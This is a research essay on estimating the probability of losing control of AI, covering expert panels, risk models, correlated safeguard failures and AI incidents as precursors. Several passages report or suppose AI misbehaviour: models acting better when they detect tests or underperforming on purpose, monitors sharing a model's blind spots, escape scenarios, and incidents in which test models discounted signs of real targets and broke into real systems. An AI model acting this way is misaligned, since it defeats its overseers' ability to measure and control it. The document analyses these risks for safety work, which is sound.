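Machine-learning researchers know how developers train AI systems and how fast the systems are improving, but most have never studied how a system might get around its overseers. Safety researchers have, and some have seen precursors of this in their own tests. But they spend their days imagining how control could fail, and people tend to overrate dangers they can easily imagine. Risk analysts can break an accident into steps and look for a single fault that would disable several safeguards. Their methods work best when engineers can list the ways a system can fail, and nobody has such a list for AI.

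Social scientists are underrated as experts on this question. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the two sides disagreed partly about whether people would notice trouble and stop it in time. Programmers have no special insight into that, but people who have studied how companies behave in a race, or why staff ignore alarms, might. Superforecasters have the best record of giving accurate probabilities, though mostly on short-range questions. In the 2022 tournament, they predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts did.

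The choice can matter a lot. In that tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. Choosing between types of expert may matter less. On the LEAP panel, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, although the questions were about AI's progress and adoption, not catastrophe.

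Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed which experts to consult. Participants thought that a meaningful estimate requires people who know both the field at risk and how AI is changing it, and that such people are very rare. They saw good generalist forecasters as a partial substitute but doubted that this would work for highly technical questions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine the two groups in a procedure where specialists give the estimates and superforecasters question their reasoning during the discussion. This division of labour seems sensible, but its designers have tested it mainly on cyberattacks.

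### Who was on the panels

Most of the people whom organisers wanted to hear from did not take part.

| Panel | People invited or eligible | Took part | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 14% |
| Delphi 2025, tracked invitations | 826 | 163 | 20% |
| LEAP, all experts in the sampling frame | 4,013 | 280 | 7% |
| LEAP, policy specialists | 881 | 96 | 11% |
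| LEAP, industry staff | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |

LEAP also let people on its list recommend others. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey, including 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Only 20 of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, whereas the pipe experts each spent a whole day with interviewers.

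The Delphi panelists already worked on AI risk. To qualify, they needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Saeri and colleagues recruited them through invitations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. The researchers warn that self-nominated experts may be more worried than the field as a whole, and that people who rate only their own specialities may be especially worried about those areas.

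In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a leading threat to humanity. The difference may help explain why the experts gave higher estimates, but it doesn't show which group was biased, because worry about AI may be a reason for attending such meetups as well as a result of it.

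### How far selection can move a median

Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 specialists, of whom 800 put the annual chance of losing control at one in a million and 200 put it at one in a thousand. The median for the whole group is one in a million. If 40% of the worried specialists reply but only 8% of the others, the organiser receives 80 high answers and 64 low ones, so the median reply is one in a thousand, which is a thousand times too high. The overall response rate in this example is 14%, the same as in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

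The linear pool is much less sensitive to who replies. It would be about 2 × 10^-4 for all 1,000 specialists and 5.6 × 10^-4 for those who answered, both above the one-in-a-million target.

For the median to jump like this, the worried specialists have to be more than four times as likely to respond as the others. LEAP gives a rough idea of the real difference. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else. A difference of that size would leave the median in the example at one in a million.

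This imbalance would raise the median most if everyone with such ties gave a higher answer than everyone without them. In that case, if nothing else affected who replied, the median reply would equal the 60th percentile of the whole group. If the answers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the 60th percentile is about 1.8 times the median. Selection of this size could raise a median of 1% to about 2%, but it could not raise a median of one in a million to 1%.

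Murphy and colleagues corrected for the imbalance by giving less weight to respondents with ties to effective altruism and more to employees of leading laboratories, and the results hardly changed. This is reassuring about the forecasts they checked, which were LEAP's forecasts of AI progress, but opinions about catastrophe may differ more between the groups. People may also decide whether to reply for unrecorded reasons, such as how worried they are. When fewer than half reply, the answers alone cannot bound the median of the whole group.

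### Conflicts of interest in both directions

Many employees of AI companies own shares in them. Anthropic went public in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, so doubts about the safety of its models can quickly affect its share price. A panel member who owns $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $200,000 if a high estimate from the panel cut the share price by 10%. Paying members for accuracy can't offset this, because the payments hardly differ between one very small probability and another.

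The same employee may have seen unreleased models, internal incident reports and safety tests that failed. A panel without such people would lack some of the best evidence, and LEAP already has few of them. Employees of leading laboratories made up 18% of the people it invited but 8% of those who responded.

Some heads of AI companies have publicly given high estimates, so owning shares doesn't always lead people to give low ones. But those estimates were about AI in general, and it is easier to call an industry dangerous than one's own next product. Employees who find the risk intolerable may also leave, so those who remain could be less worried, on average, than everyone who has seen the same evidence, including those who left.

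Safety researchers have the opposite problem, because their jobs, grants and standing can depend on others taking the risk seriously. One who estimated the risk at one in a million a year would give funders a reason to spend their money elsewhere. The same funders can support both the research and the surveys. LEAP received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded AI safety work. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the data or analysis.

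None of this shows that anyone slants their answers to suit their interests, but it affects how much an answer should persuade others. A very low estimate is more convincing from a safety researcher, who may lose by giving it, than from an AI company employee who owns shares in the company. The employee is more convincing when the estimate is high. A panel meant to support a one-in-a-million claim should therefore include some people who would benefit from rejecting it.

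Readers can take experts' interests into account only if they know about them. Naming the panel members helps. The nuclear pipe studies named theirs, so outsiders can tell that one member later helped to re-examine the panel's estimates. Many members of the Delphi panel are co-authors of the study, but they answered anonymously, and the study reports only group results. Saeri and colleagues say that this limits the influence of individual interests. It does make it easier for employees to speak freely, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether employees gave lower estimates than everyone else. Organisers could solve much of this problem by publishing each answer without a name but with the expert's type of employer and financial interests.

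Specialists with conflicts of interest, such as company staff and safety researchers, could present evidence and answer questions, as proponents do in a nuclear SSHAC study, while other people give the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues' workshop recommended a similar separation for organisations, so that none audits a developer to which it also sells services.

Finding enough evaluators may be hard. People from industry made up 22% of LEAP's experts, and 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, broadly defined to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Excluding both groups could remove up to half the panel, including many of the people who know most about advanced AI.

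Witnesses from a company also control much of the evidence. Outsiders can't see a company's internal records unless it shares them, whereas rival seismologists can examine the same fault. Many of the workshop's participants therefore favoured tiered disclosure, in which trusted bodies see details that the public does not, and suggested legal protection for companies that report a danger before they have fixed it. Without such access, evaluators would judge only the evidence the company chose to show them.

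### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Even experts without conflicts of interest may all make the same mistake because they have read the same things. In the 2022 tournament, the background material on AI extinction listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were exactly 5%. Seeing each other's answers between Delphi rounds can also make shared mistakes more likely. Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person, so shared errors remain.

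Suppose *n* experts make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average is then 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be if the errors were unrelated. Dividing *n* by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent experts whose average would be equally reliable:

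*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Twenty experts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9 independent experts.

| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 20 experts | 272 experts | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 272 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The effective number of experts never exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between them, however many join. At a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 272, the size of the Delphi study's, is hardly better than a panel of 20.

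Nobody can measure the correlation between experts' errors about AI catastrophe, because that would require knowing the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters on ordinary questions. The correlation may well be higher for AI experts, since most forecasters underestimated AI progress at the same time and for much the same reasons.

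Correlation between experts' errors can decide whether a panel meets the one-in-a-million target. Suppose the geometric pool of 20 experts' estimates is one in ten million a year, and each expert's error is centred on the truth with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. If the errors are independent, there is a 5% chance that the true risk is above 2.3 × 10^-7, so the panel meets the target. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, there is a 5% chance that the true risk is above about 1.6 × 10^-6, so the panel misses it.

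Organisers can do more about this by varying the panel than by enlarging it. For example, 20 experts in four groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and 0.1 between groups, are equivalent to about 4.4 independent experts. A panel of 272 people who all have a correlation of 0.5 with each other is equivalent to about two. But different job titles don't guarantee different information. The professions in LEAP may have given similar forecasts because the evidence was clear, or because they had all read the same reports. To find out, organisers could ask the experts what evidence their estimates depend on and check how much of it overlaps.

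### Language models as experts

Suitable people are scarce, so some risk analysts have asked AI models instead. According to Murray and colleagues, a human panel may need up to a month of part-time work to complete one risk model. They therefore gave a language model five invented profiles, including an experienced tester of corporate defences. They asked for an estimate and reasons under each profile, then averaged the estimates. These changed sensibly when attackers or defences were stronger, and closely followed the estimates of one of two human groups.

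*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of a ransomware scenario, found that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the human experts did. Unlike the human experts' answers, theirs didn't always imply more risk when the AI available to attackers could solve harder tasks.

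Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, ran complete Delphi studies with language models as both the panel and the mediator. They first tested the models on questions with known answers, such as how often a particular AI agent succeeds at a set of hacking tasks. The two most advanced models were off by about five percentage points on average. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. When they repeated a human panel's study of melting ice sheets, the models' median estimate for 2050 under strong warming was about half the panel's. Across the studies, models and people agreed more closely on estimates near known figures than on long extrapolations.

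An estimate for loss of control would be almost entirely extrapolation, and none of these tests involved a probability near one in a million. An average error of five percentage points is acceptable when estimating a success rate of 40%, but it is 50,000 times the one-in-a-million target.

Adding more simulated experts doesn't help much. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's studies, first answers from different profiles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and by only 0.5 points after the mediator's feedback. Answers from different models stayed more than four points apart, but different models may also share errors. Spiro compared three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

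That figure probably exaggerates the problem. Spiro measured each error as the difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so two forecasters who say 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows more generally that apparent excess agreement between models can almost disappear with a different baseline, such as one that allows for some questions being hard for everybody. Spiro's models are also outdated, but better ones may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions, even when different companies had built them.

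On AI catastrophe, the models have another source of shared error. Their training data probably include the published surveys, so a model's estimate may largely reproduce human experts' opinions. A regulator who combined that estimate with the experts' own would then be counting the same opinions twice.

The companies being assessed also build many of the best models, and a developer could train its model to give lower risk estimates without outsiders noticing. Jackson and colleagues describe using AI to judge the risks of AI as circular, and warn that more capable models may recognise an evaluation and bias their answers. Excluding the assessed company's own models would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but its competitors' models may miss the same risks.

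Language models look more useful for preparing a human panel. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware study, the simulated experts' written reasons revealed that a question about the size of the ransom was ambiguous. Most of them had multiplied the typical payment by the chance that a victim pays, but the question was meant to cover only victims who pay. After the researchers clarified the question, one model's answers came within 6% of the human median. An organiser could use models to find such ambiguities before consulting human experts.

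## Eliciting parts of a risk model instead of the final probability

In component elicitation, analysts build a model of how an accident could happen, experts estimate its inputs, and the model calculates the final probability. The experts don't need an intuition about one in a million, because the model can reach a number that small by multiplying numbers like one in ten. The volcano panel at Yucca Mountain worked roughly this way. However, the result depends on whether the model is right, as well as on the experts.

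### 1,920 measurable quantities

When a reactor releases radioactive material, the harm depends on the weather, on what people eat and on how their bodies respond to radiation. By 1990 the European Commission and the US NRC had each finished a computer code to calculate this harm, called COSYMA and MACCS respectively. In earlier studies of such codes, the developers had mostly chosen the uncertainty ranges for the inputs. *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* (Goossens, Harper and colleagues, 2000) describes a joint project, begun in 1991, to get the ranges from specialists instead. Sixty-eight experts on eight panels answered 1,920 questions, according to *Expert judgement elicitation on probabilistic accident consequence codes* (Goossens and Cooke).

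The experts estimated only quantities that someone could measure, at least in principle. Many of the codes' inputs can't be measured, because they are constants in a formula fitted to data. The organisers therefore asked about what the formula predicts, which even an expert who disliked the formula could estimate. For example, they asked how concentrated the plume would be at five distances downwind, given the wind speed, the roughness of the ground and the height of the release. Analysts then worked backwards to the constants that would reproduce the experts' answers.

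The experts had six to ten weeks and could use any method they liked. They gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles with written reasons, and described how the quantities depended on each other. The analysts gave every expert equal weight, which made the combined ranges wide wherever the experts disagreed.

The combined 90% range for the whole-body dose that would kill half the adults who received it quickly was 2.2 to 4.5 gray, a factor of two. Goossens and Cooke say the widest ranges spanned about three orders of magnitude, but in their table the upper bound for thyroid cancer deaths is about a million times the lower one. Ranges were fairly narrow for radiation from material on the ground, where experts could use measurements made after Chernobyl. A final death toll alone would not have shown which inputs were well known and which were close to guesses.

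This is a good use of elicitation, but an AI developer would need it to do more. The codes start from a release that has already happened, so no panel had to say how likely an accident was. The experts also didn't have to believe the codes were right, and their answers couldn't validate the codes.

### What makes a model validated

People validate a model by comparing its predictions with observations not used to build it, under conditions like those in which the model will be used. Atmospheric scientists can validate a plume model, for example, by releasing a harmless tracer gas and measuring it downwind. A model that does well over flat grassland may still fail in a city, so validation always applies to a particular range of uses.

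Reactor risk models don't meet this standard for core melts, because too few core melts have happened. But engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail. They also know from the plant's drawings which combinations of failures would uncover the fuel, whereas AI developers have no comparable drawings.

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues organised discussed how to validate AI risk models but did not resolve the problem. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened, and the near misses are poorly documented. Nobody can show that such a model is valid without observing the outcomes it is meant to help avoid. The participants suggested testing single components in experiments and checking whether a model's conclusions stay stable when its inputs change. Stability is weak evidence of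 validity, though, because a model that leaves out the most likely route to disaster can give the same wrong answer for every plausible set of inputs.

### A risk model for cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt to do this for AI comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Murray and colleagues described its six-step method in December 2025, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it.

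The analysts first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. In their cyber example this gave 560 combinations, and they modelled nine scenarios. In the second step they write each scenario as a product:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

The risk models split an attack's chance of success into steps that all have to work, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

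The third step is to estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using past attacks and expert review. To test the review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. They tested only one reviewer, but other organisers should copy the test. For loss of control, a reviewer probably could not tell a false number from a sincere one.

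The fourth step is to pick an indicator of what an AI system can do. One indicator used was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that the analysts ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. In the fifth step, experts say how each factor would change with the indicator. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given step if it had an AI system that could solve puzzles up to a certain difficulty.

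For these questions, the analysts used the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion between the two private rounds. In each round, an expert gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two limits. The model of ransomware attacks on small companies had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, which could require fifty such estimates from each expert in each round. The analysts approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. These nine covered only the ransomware scenario, and the analysts used language models in place of experts for the other eight.

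The last step is a simulation in which a computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Using one expert at a time preserves relationships between that expert's answers, since someone who expects more attackers may also expect larger ransoms.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage, but *Toward Quantitative Modeling* advises against using its exact figures for decisions. The answers also contained some odd mistakes. One expert, apparently without noticing, gave a number that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. These mistakes were visible because the experts estimated each part separately, and a survey that asks only for the final probability would have hidden them.

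Murray and colleagues think the method should also work for loss of control, though it would have much less to build on. Cybercrime has a catalogue of tactics, a record of attacks and a period before AI to use as a baseline. Loss of control has no agreed catalogue, and a baseline without AI makes no sense for it.

### Six steps to catastrophe

The best-known component estimate for loss of control is older and simpler. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, split the risk through 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier ones had happened.

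| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Building AI systems that plan and outperform people at important tasks becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power against their designers' wishes are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
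| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, or roughly one in a thousand per year. That annual rate is a thousand times the one-in-a-million target. A year later Carlsmith had raised the total to more than 10%.

The breakdown makes it easy to see where people disagree, but it didn't bring their estimates together. When reviewers put their own numbers on the same steps, their totals ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The lowest total is well under one in a million per year. Moderate inputs can also produce a risk of about one in a million per year, which adds up to about 0.005% by 2070. Six steps at 19% each give that total. Many people would accept 19% as a cautious guess for any one step without realising what six such guesses imply together.

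### How the list of steps changes the answer

If an outcome requires every step in a chain to happen, adding steps tends to lower its estimated probability. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. At 50% each, that came to about 2%, and Trump won. One surprising result does not prove the estimate wrong, but a candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than people thought, so the chances of surviving the later ones should rise. People often forget to make this adjustment. They are also reluctant to say that a step is nearly certain. If nobody goes above 90%, the estimate for a chain of twenty steps can't exceed about 12%. At 50% per step, it is just under one in a million.

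Splitting an outcome into alternatives has the opposite effect and raises the total estimate. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked people the probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. The event was the same, but the longer description reminded people of more ways it could happen. An AI developer could therefore get a lower total by describing the routes to disaster in broad categories and the obstacles on each route in great detail. This could happen without any intent to mislead, because engineers know most about the obstacles they built.

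Routes that nobody lists are a more serious problem. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed one group of people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with branches for causes such as the battery, starter and ignition, and one for "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without three of the branches. The first group had attributed 47% of failures to those three branches and "all other problems" combined, so the second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

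Engineers can add a "leak term" to a model to cover the paths it leaves out, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity and say they don't claim to have included every path. Jackson and colleagues' workshop concluded that many current models may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help in comparing safeguards, but showing that a risk is below a limit requires an upper bound.

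A developer who wants to claim one in a million therefore needs a leak term below one in a million. To estimate it, experts have to judge how likely people are to lose control in a way that isn't on the list. Component elicitation was meant to avoid asking directly for the probability of a very rare event like this. The question may even be harder than the original, because the experts have to judge routes that they haven't thought of and that nobody has designed a safeguard against.

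### Six safeguards and one shared cause

Even a complete list of failures doesn't show whether they are related. Suppose an AI system gets one serious chance a year to escape control, and it succeeds only if six safeguards all fail. Each safeguard fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the annual probability of escape is 0.1^6, or one in a million.

Estimating the risk from separate safeguards also greatly reduces the number of tests needed to support it. By the rule of three, thirty trials without a failure put the upper limit on one safeguard's failure probability at about 10%. Six safeguards therefore need 180 trials, and multiplying their limits gives about one in a million. Testing that figure directly would take three million trials. The reduction depends entirely on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently.

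Now suppose there is a 1% chance of some shared cause that raises each safeguard's failure probability to 0.5. The annual probability becomes

0.99 × 0.1^6 + 0.01 × 0.5^6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^-4,

about 160 times the target. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding four more safeguards of the same kind would bring the independent part down to one in ten billion, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. To keep the shared cause's contribution to one in a million with six safeguards, the developer would have to show that its probability is below about one in 16,000.

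Testing the safeguards one at a time would hardly reveal the problem, because the shared cause raises each one's average failure rate only from 10% to 10.4%, too small a change to detect in a few hundred trials. Testing all six together is much better. About 19,000 joint trials without a complete failure would rule out a probability of complete failure as high as 1.6 × 10^-4, and running that many trials is feasible for software. But this works only if the shared cause occurs as often in tests as in real use.

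Misleading test results are one plausible shared cause of error. If an AI model can tell when it is being tested and behaves better as a result, every safeguard that developers checked with those tests may be weaker than they think. A model might also do worse on purpose, or testers might not try hard enough to bring out what it can do. Murray and colleagues assume in their own risk models that test results are accurate. They expect that if risk models included the possibility of inaccurate results, it would outweigh every other parameter, because such results would make all the models underestimate the risk at once.

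Other shared causes are more ordinary. A developer may use copies of one model both to do the work and to monitor it, which gives the monitor the same blind spots. Staff in a hurry to release a product may cut short several checks in the same week. A thief with an administrator's password could switch off most of the safeguards together, much as the tsunami at Fukushima made several safeguards fail at once.

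Reactor engineers handle shared causes partly by using operating records to estimate the share of a component's failures that also disable its duplicates. Suppose six safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If only one in a thousand of one safeguard's failures also disabled the other five, all six would fail together at least once in 10,000 tries on average. There are hardly any such records for AI safeguards. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, since a system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others. Asking experts about the dependence between each pair of parameters soon becomes laborious, because five parameters form ten pairs and ten form forty-five.

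The 1% and the 0.5 in this example are made up. A developer might be able to defend lower values, but only with good evidence about the shared cause. No amount of evidence that each safeguard fails only one time in ten would settle those values.

### Uncertain inputs, means and medians

Now suppose experts aren't sure how good the six safeguards are. Each one, independently of the others, is equally likely to be strong and fail 2% of the time or weak and fail 50% of the time. In the median case, three are strong and three are weak, so the chance that all six fail is 0.02^3 × 0.5^3, or one in a million. The average failure probability of each safeguard is 0.26, so the mean chance that all six fail is 0.26^6, or about 3 × 10^-4, which is three hundred times the median.

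If the safeguards are all strong or all weak together, perhaps because the same team built them, the mean rises to nearly 1%. A developer could honestly quote the one in a million from the first case as the median of its simulated results. But a regulator deciding whether to allow the system should use the mean, because it is the probability of disaster given what the experts know.

In *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates collected estimates for steps like Carlsmith's from a few dozen people and ran a simulation with them. The main result was a risk of about 1.6%, which Bates presented as much lower than the usual estimates because those had ignored the uncertainty in each input. But 1.6% is a geometric mean, which gives little weight to the simulated worlds with a high risk. If a simulation draws its inputs independently, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, so uncertainty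 about the inputs can't lower the arithmetic mean. Bates did find that, on these people's answers, the risk is low in most possible worlds and high in a few. Since nobody knows which world is ours, the overall probability must give the high-risk worlds their full weight.

The cyber models show how much the mean can depend on the upper tail. In the human experts' ransomware results, the mean lay above the middle half of the simulated values. In two other scenarios, AI seemed to reduce the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* attributes this partly to language models that replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetric ones. This removed the upper tail and lowered the mean, although nothing had made the attacks less dangerous. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total when a few enormous losses make up most of it, and they recommend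 modelling such losses separately.

A simulation can also make guesses look more precise than they are if the analyst treats related guesses as unrelated. Suppose a model adds up ten routes to disaster, and experts think each has a probability between 0 and 2%. If the simulation draws the ten values independently, high and low ones mostly cancel, and 90% of the totals fall between about 7% and 13%. But if the experts would be wrong about all ten for the same reason, such as misjudging how capable AI will be, the range runs from 1% to 19%.

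### What people can check

The best argument for component elicitation is that events can publicly disprove parts of the model. If a model predicts that a new AI system will increase damage from ransomware tenfold and the damage stays flat, the people who built it have to explain why. A survey estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100 can't be tested this way in time to be useful.

Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before running uplift studies, which are experiments that compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without AI. Jackson and colleagues' workshop also recommended uplift studies, and it recommended recording every assumption in a risk model, with the evidence for it and how confident the modellers are. When a more capable AI system appears or someone documents a new type of attack, the modellers can look up which assumptions it affects and ask the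 experts again about only those. The workshop also favoured building several risk models with different structures, because a result that all of them share depends less on any one modeller's choices.

Developers could already measure some components of a risk model for loss of control. They can plant bad behaviour and see how often a monitor misses it, or pay people to try to break out of a test environment. They can also run a drill to time how quickly staff can shut down a system across several data centres. These measurements are useful even if nobody multiplies them into a final probability, because a monitor that misses half the bad behaviour needs replacing whatever that probability is.

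People can check only the components that fail often enough to observe, which excludes the leak term and the shared causes. The measurements also go out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues note that AI systems and the attacks on them change at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change caused which. Checking components improves a model and can expose a bad one, but a model can pass every available check and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand in the parts nobody could test.

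### AI incidents as precursors

Real incidents could fill some of the gap. Since 1979 the NRC has run a programme that calculates how close serious reactor events came to damaging the core. An event counts as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million. Analysts calculate that chance using a plant model whose failure rates are based largely on operating records. Such records were missing for pipe breaks, so the conditional probabilities came from the expert panel.

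AI incidents in 2026 provided some candidates. Several companies disclosed that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had entered real organisations' computer systems. Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and Meta and Google confirmed similar ones. In Anthropic's cases, the testers had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected the test to the internet. The models saw signs that the systems were real but discounted them and carried on.

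These incidents are direct evidence about shared causes of failure. A risk model might list the isolation of the test environment as one safeguard and the AI model's unwillingness to attack real targets as another, and multiply their failure rates. In these tests, the second safeguard was weakest when the first had failed, because the AI models had been told that no target was real.

The incidents are less useful for calculating a rate. Companies found and disclosed them after the fact, so the true number may be higher. Outsiders also don't know how many comparable tests ran without trouble, so they have no denominator for the rate. And because the models were instructed to hack something, the incidents can't be used to estimate how often a model would do so unprompted.

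Suppose companies solved all this with complete, honest reporting. The calculation would be

loss-of-control rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor becomes loss of control.

If there are *n* incidents in *T* years, the precursor rate is *n*/*T*. If none of them led to loss of control, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the probability that an incident does. Multiplying the two gives about 3/*T*, because the number of incidents cancels out. After ten years, the upper limit is about 0.3 per year whether there were fifty harmless break-ins or fifty thousand, which is the same limit we would get from knowing only that ten years had passed without a loss of control.

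To do better, analysts have to divide the path from incident to catastrophe into stages and find evidence about each one. The values here are illustrative.

| Factor | Value | Source of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised entries into real systems | 10 per year | Incident reports |
| Chance that the system then sets itself up on computers its developer doesn't control | 1 in 100 | Tests on isolated networks, later incidents |
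| Chance that the first attempt to stop it fails | 1 in 10 | Drills, later incidents |
| Chance that people then have no clear way to regain control | Must be 1 in 10,000 or less | Judgement |

The first three factors give one case every hundred years in which a system is loose and the first response has failed. The one-in-a-million target is then met only if people are unable to regain control in at most one in 10,000 such cases. An expert might reasonably believe this, because governments could disconnect data centres or cut off electricity, and an AI system needs a lot of specialised hardware to run. Another expert might say one in ten, reasoning that a system able to get that far would have prepared for those responses. The total would then be one in a thousand per year.

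This is still progress, because the experts now judge a one-in-10,000 chance instead of a one-in-a-million chance, and they can argue about something specific. But the students in the 1977 experiment were wrong 13% of the time when they gave odds of 10,000 to 1, and there is no record of how well AI experts would do. More incidents would improve the estimates in the first three rows but barely improve the last. People have regained control every time so far, but from weaker systems than the ones the estimate is about.

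## Expert judgement in developers' safety arguments and in regulation

Anthropic uses a phrase rather than a probability to report the chance that its own models will work against it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) studied Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when they began. They concluded that the risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible". They called the document a risk report because they were not arguing that the company had met a risk level set in advance.

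*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the analysis behind that phrase took six months, used information from hundreds of people and filled 60 pages. The team had capability tests, audits of the model's behaviour, monitoring data and experience with earlier models, which is far more internal evidence than any survey panel has seen. But the team gave one joint verdict, so readers can't tell how much its members disagreed.

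Anthropic has since repeated the exercise for newer models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covered four threats. It rated sabotage by AI models and help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", automated research "very low", and new kinds of weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In April, Anthropic called the risk from misaligned actions very low but higher than for previous models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised this rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

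| Published | What Anthropic rated | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage, mainly by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Harmful misaligned actions by a newer model | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes situations | Low |

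### What "very low" could mean

Some institutions that report probabilities in words publish the numerical range each term covers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities up to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for those up to 1%. American intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for 5% to 20%. Neither scale has a separate term for probabilities as low as one in a million.

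Anthropic (2026) said its risk reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the February summary gives no probability for any of its four ratings. The only number near the ratings is in a footnote and concerns the size of the harm, with Anthropic giving priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more.

That footnote allows a rough calculation. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a thousand and an act of sabotage would raise it by half, adding five in 10,000. To keep the expected addition below one in a million, the yearly chance of such sabotage has to be below one in 500. In ordinary use, "very low" could mean one in 100, which would make the addition five times that limit, or one in 10,000, which would make it a twentieth of the limit.

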